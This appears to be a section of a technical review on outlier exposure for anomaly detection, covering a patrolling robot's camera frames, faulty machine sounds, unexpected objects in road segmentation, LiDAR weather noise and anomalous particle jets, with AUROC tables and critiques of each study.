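In most image benchmarks the outliers come from a different dataset than the in-distribution data, so a detector can score well by recognising how the images were collected or resized. Practical data often lack these cues because the same camera or microphone records both the normal state and the faults, and an anomaly may fill only a small part of an image. Applied tests can also reveal problems that AUROC doesn't measure, such as lower accuracy on the system's main task. However, researchers choose auxiliary outliers to suit a task they already know, so a gain may be weak evidence that the detector will catch unexpected anomalies.

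### A robot patrolling corridors

For *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues steered a small wheeled robot through office and university corridors and recorded 132,838 camera frames. The normal frames show tidy, empty corridors. The others contain 16 types of anomaly, including a misaligned camera, puddles, open doors, people and small screws on the floor. The researchers staged most of these anomalies.

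They trained an autoencoder on the normal frames to compress each image to 128 numbers, then fitted RealNVP to these numbers. The penalised version adds the margin loss, with a margin of 100 nats. Training used 56,066 normal frames and 18,201 anomalous ones.

| Detector | Trained on anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | No | 67% |
| Ordinary RealNVP | No | 73% |
| Two-class classifier on the same 128 numbers | Yes | 73% |
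| RealNVP with the margin loss | Yes | 80% |

The 9,515 anomalous test frames came from separate recording sequences but covered the same 16 anomaly types, so the 7-point gain mostly reflects better detection of hazards included in training. To test other hazards, Mantegazza and colleagues exposed the flow to between 1 and 12 randomly chosen types, repeating this 30 times for each number. Detection improved mostly on the exposed types. Detection of the left-out types did not get worse, but it improved only slightly, and only when training included more than six types.

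The penalised flow benefited somewhat from even a few known anomalies. It reached 75% with 64 anomalous frames, and the gains levelled off after about 1,024. The classifier did worse than the penalised flow at every number of anomalies tested, and significantly worse than the ordinary flow with fewer than 64. The classifier and the penalised flow used the same features and anomalies, so the comparison is fair, and it supports keeping a density model when known anomalies are scarce.

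Neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical, so the test set is less varied than its size suggests. Mantegazza and colleagues averaged over ten training runs for both flows and the classifier, but this does not measure how much the result would change with other hazards. The validation set contained no anomalies, so if they chose the margin and its weight by AUROC, they must have used anomalies from the training or test set. Some of the remaining errors may come from the autoencoder, which works on images of 64 × 64 pixels. A screw on the floor could disappear at that size, and changing the penalty on the flow would not help detect it.

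### Faulty machines

Machine sounds provide a stricter test, because training can be done without recordings of faults. In *Flow-based Self-supervised Density Estimation for Anomalous Sound Detection*, Dohi, Endo and colleagues (2021) used ten-second recordings of 23 machines of six types. For each machine, they trained a flow to assign high likelihood to its normal sounds and low likelihood to those of other machines of the same type. The test anomalies were sounds the machine made when faulty.

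Their first loss was the negative training of Kirichenko and colleagues. The table gives AUROC for Glow.

| Machine type | Ordinary Glow | Penalised Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 75.9% | 92.2% |
| Toy conveyor | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Fan | 71.5% | 74.9% |
| Pump | 76.3% | 83.4% |
| Slider | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Valve | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| All 23 machines | 79.4% | 85.2% |

A second version of the loss halved the weight on the outliers and dropped the penalty for any outlier already less likely than every target sound in the batch. This let the flow fit the target sounds better, but the average AUROC hardly changed, at 85.0%. Another flow, MAF, sometimes output infinities under either loss when its layers rescaled their inputs. Schirrmeister and colleagues' penalised Glow had a similar problem on images.

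The gain depended on closely related outliers. For one pump, AUROC was 69.6% without a penalty and 74.2% with other pumps as outliers. With any of the five other machine types as outliers, it was between 69.4% and 71.1%. Dohi and colleagues explain that other pumps share most of the target's sound, so the model can separate the two likelihoods only by using details specific to one pump. Similarly, they think the gain on toy conveyors was small because the conveyors differ too much from one another. The pump experiment covers only one machine, but it suggests that transfer to unseen faults requires auxiliary sounds very close to the normal ones.

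In *Anomalous Sound Detection as a Simple Binary Classification Problem*, Primus, Haunschmid and colleagues (2020) had already trained plain two-class classifiers on recordings from the same challenge. These classifiers beat an ordinary flow and an autoencoder when the outliers included recordings of machines of the same type, made under the same conditions. On average, 512 outlier recordings were enough to beat the flow, except on toy conveyors.

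Poorly matched outliers often worsened detection. When the outliers came only from other machine types, AUROC fell substantially for sliders, toy cars and valves. Outliers from AudioSet, which includes speech, animal sounds and music, improved detection over the baselines for four machine types but worsened it for toy cars and valves. Machine sounds recorded with different equipment lowered AUROC for every type except toy conveyors. Primus and colleagues suspect that when the outliers are too dissimilar, the classifier can separate them using simple statistics without learning anything useful about faults.

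A penalised flow may be safer in this respect, since the wrong outliers left its AUROC on the pump close to that of an ordinary flow. But pumps were not among the machines on which the classifier did worst, and neither group compared a penalised flow with a two-class classifier trained on the same outliers. Dohi and colleagues compared theirs with a classifier that predicts which machine made a sound. For toy cars, the lowest AUROC on any machine was 55.7% for that classifier and 80.1% for penalised Glow. For fans, it was about 50% for the classifier, penalised Glow and ordinary Glow, so the penalty did not improve detection on the hardest fan.

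More recent work on sound has included real faults in the training data. *Serial-OE* (2025) presents an outlier exposure method that can also learn from small amounts of anomalous sound, which is closer to the patrolling robot's setting.

### Unexpected objects on the road

A segmentation network for driving gives every pixel a label such as road, car or building. It has no label for lost cargo or a large rock, so it may label them as road. To get an outlier score for each pixel, researchers cut objects out of general photo collections, paste them into road scenes and train the network to give those pixels high energy or low density.

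In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues to each pixel and added an "abstain" class to the network. Their loss divides the score for this class by the square of the pixel's energy, which makes abstaining easier where the energy is high. The divisor is 144 at the energy threshold for normal pixels (−12) and 36 at the threshold for outliers (−6).

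The pasted objects came from 297 images in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Tian and colleagues excluded images containing objects from the normal road classes or the kinds of objects that appear as anomalies in their validation and test sets. They tested on LostAndFound, which contains photographs of real obstacles on roads. The table includes average precision (AP), which, like AUPR, summarizes the precision-recall curve.

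| Training | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 94.5% | 66.4% | 15.7% |
| Extra outlier class | 96.9% | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Energy margin loss | 97.9% | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstain class, fixed divisor | 98.7% | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Full method | 99.8% | 78.3% | 0.8% |

The energy margin loss alone roughly halved the false alarms, but adding an outlier class (the abstain class) to an ordinary classifier did about as well. Most of the further improvement came from combining the two, so the energy margin loss contributes less than the full method's score suggests.

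The pasted objects did not have to resemble the test obstacles. Tian and colleagues repeated the training with a single COCO class, about 1% of the total, and averaged the results over six random choices, which included classes such as dining tables and clocks. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, a relabelled part of the same data, AP was 53.6% with one class and 57.9% with three quarters of the classes, compared with 16.1% for the energy without outliers. A network could in principle learn to recognise the edges left by pasting, but that cannot explain the gain because these test obstacles were really on the road. This is some of the best applied evidence that training on one kind of outlier can help with another.

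The method works less broadly than one might expect from its scores. The LostAndFound evaluation covers mainly the road surface, where almost any object is an anomaly. Tian and colleagues also used results on the public validation sets to choose among saved versions of the network. The full method's AP was 58.8% on the validation images and 44.2% on the hidden test set. On Road Anomaly, which has 60 internet pictures with animals, rocks and other obstacles of many sizes, the method lowered FPR95 from 70.2% to 44.6%. This is a large gain, but almost half of the normal pixels still cause false alarms. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective on this dataset.

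*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) combines a classifier with a density. Its network has one output for the probability that a pixel is an outlier and another for an unnormalised density, computed from the class scores as in JEM. Training lowers this density on objects pasted from ADE20k, another photo collection. The detection score is the logarithm of the outlier probability minus the logarithm of the density. The outputs compared as follows on the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound:

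| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier probability | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| Density | 60.5% | 7.4% |
| Both | 63.8% | 6.1% |

The density did much better than the classifier output here. But both outputs share a network that Grcić and colleagues trained on all the losses together, so the classifier might have done better or worse if they had trained it separately.

Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023), in *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*, compared training with and without the density penalty, using a smaller, faster network on StreetHazards, a set of simulated road scenes. Both versions trained on pasted objects and used the combined score at test time. Leaving the penalty out gave slightly better detection, with an AP of 24.6% against 23.8% and an AUROC of 94.5% against 93.7%. In the version trained without the penalty, adding the density to the outlier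 probability still lowered FPR95 from 31.3% to 16.5%. Delić and colleagues suspect that the small network lacked the capacity for all the tasks at once. Their report, from a master's seminar, covers one dataset and gives no variation between training runs, so the small differences in AP and AUROC may be noise.

The penalty also reduced segmentation quality in this experiment. Segmentation quality is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area. When anomalies were present and the detector overrode the labels of pixels it flagged, the average IoU over the normal classes was 44.3% without the penalty and 37.6% with it. The original DenseHybrid network's IoU on StreetHazards also fell, from 63.0% when evaluated without anomalies to 45.8% when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous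 pixels.

Delić and colleagues warn that results can look too good when pasted objects resemble the test anomalies. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) describes generating the outliers instead, using a flow trained together with the segmentation network. The flow's samples are pasted into the road scene as patches, and the network learns to give every class equal probability within them. The flow also learns to give a high likelihood to the part of the scene that each patch replaced, which keeps its samples near the edge of the normal data.

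Delić and colleagues got worse results with generated outliers than with real ones. The best AP with generated outliers was 16.7%, about 8 points below the best result with pasted objects. The density penalty seemed to help with generated patches, since AP was only 12.1% without it, but the flow's training also differed between these versions.

### Snow and spray in laser scans

LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser light, and rain, snow, fog and spray create false points in their three-dimensional scans. In *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) trained a network with the energy margin loss, using the false points as outliers and points on roads, buildings and vehicles as in-distribution data. Weather points can be rare in a scan, so the loss averages over each group separately.

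Piroli and colleagues report an average AUROC of 99.3% and an average FPR95 of 0.5% over four datasets when training and test data contained the same weather effect. The best earlier network, which classified points directly, had an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR95 of 3.4%. The networks had different architectures, so the loss may not explain the difference. Because the auxiliary outliers were labelled examples of the test anomalies, these figures measure supervised detection, not transfer to new kinds of anomaly. Piroli and colleagues also report that their method is more robust than earlier ones to weather effects absent from training.

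### Unusual particle jets

In collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Most are background, known as QCD jets. A decaying heavy particle can also produce a jet, often with several cores, or prongs. In *Variational Autoencoders for Anomalous Jet Tagging* (2020), Cheng, Arguin and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on 600,000 simulated QCD jets to detect other kinds of jets.

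The ordinary model mostly detected heavy jets, because its outlier score rose with the jet's mass. Selecting jets by such a score distorts the background, which is a problem for physicists who look for a new particle as a bump in the mass distribution. Cheng and colleagues first added a term that penalises any dependence of the score on mass. Detection then collapsed, and many anomalous jets got lower outlier scores than QCD jets.

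They next exposed the model to 120,000 simulated jets from W bosons, which have two prongs. They varied the W boson mass and resampled the jets until their masses had the same distribution as those of QCD jets, so mass could not help the model tell the two apart. One version of the penalty applies a margin to the divergence between the encoder's output and the prior, and this divergence is also the test score. The table compares this version's AUROC with those of the ordinary model and the model with the term that discourages mass dependence.

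| Test jets, mass in GeV | Ordinary model | Term against mass dependence | W jets as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, 80 | 66.5% | 40.7% | 91.3% |
| W, 174 | 82.7% | 40.0% | 83.2% |
| Top quark, three prongs, 80 | 72.0% | 49.5% | 74.9% |
| Top quark, three prongs, 174 | 89.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Higgs, resembling two prongs, 174 | 74.7% | 34.1% | 73.9% |
| Higgs, four prongs, 174 | 86.6% | 61.9% | 62.5% |

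The largest improvement over the ordinary model was on light W jets, the kind used as outliers. Detection fell by about 15 points for heavy top jets and by 24 for four-prong Higgs jets. Cheng and colleagues attribute these losses mainly to removing mass information, which had made heavy jets easy to detect.

The fairer comparison is between the two models that ignore mass, and the one exposed to W jets is better on every row. The gain shrinks as the heavy jets look less like W jets, from 40 points for Higgs jets that resemble two prongs to 9 for top jets and less than 1 for four-prong Higgs jets. This suggests that the model learned to recognise two-prong structure more than departure from QCD jets in general. The review *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning in particle physics* (2024) accordingly describes the exposed jets as signal events, meaning examples of what the search is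 looking for.

The experiment used the W jets both to improve detection and to remove the dependence on mass, so it changed two things at once. Training with W jets whose masses did not match the background would show whether exposure itself worsens detection of heavy top and Higgs jets.
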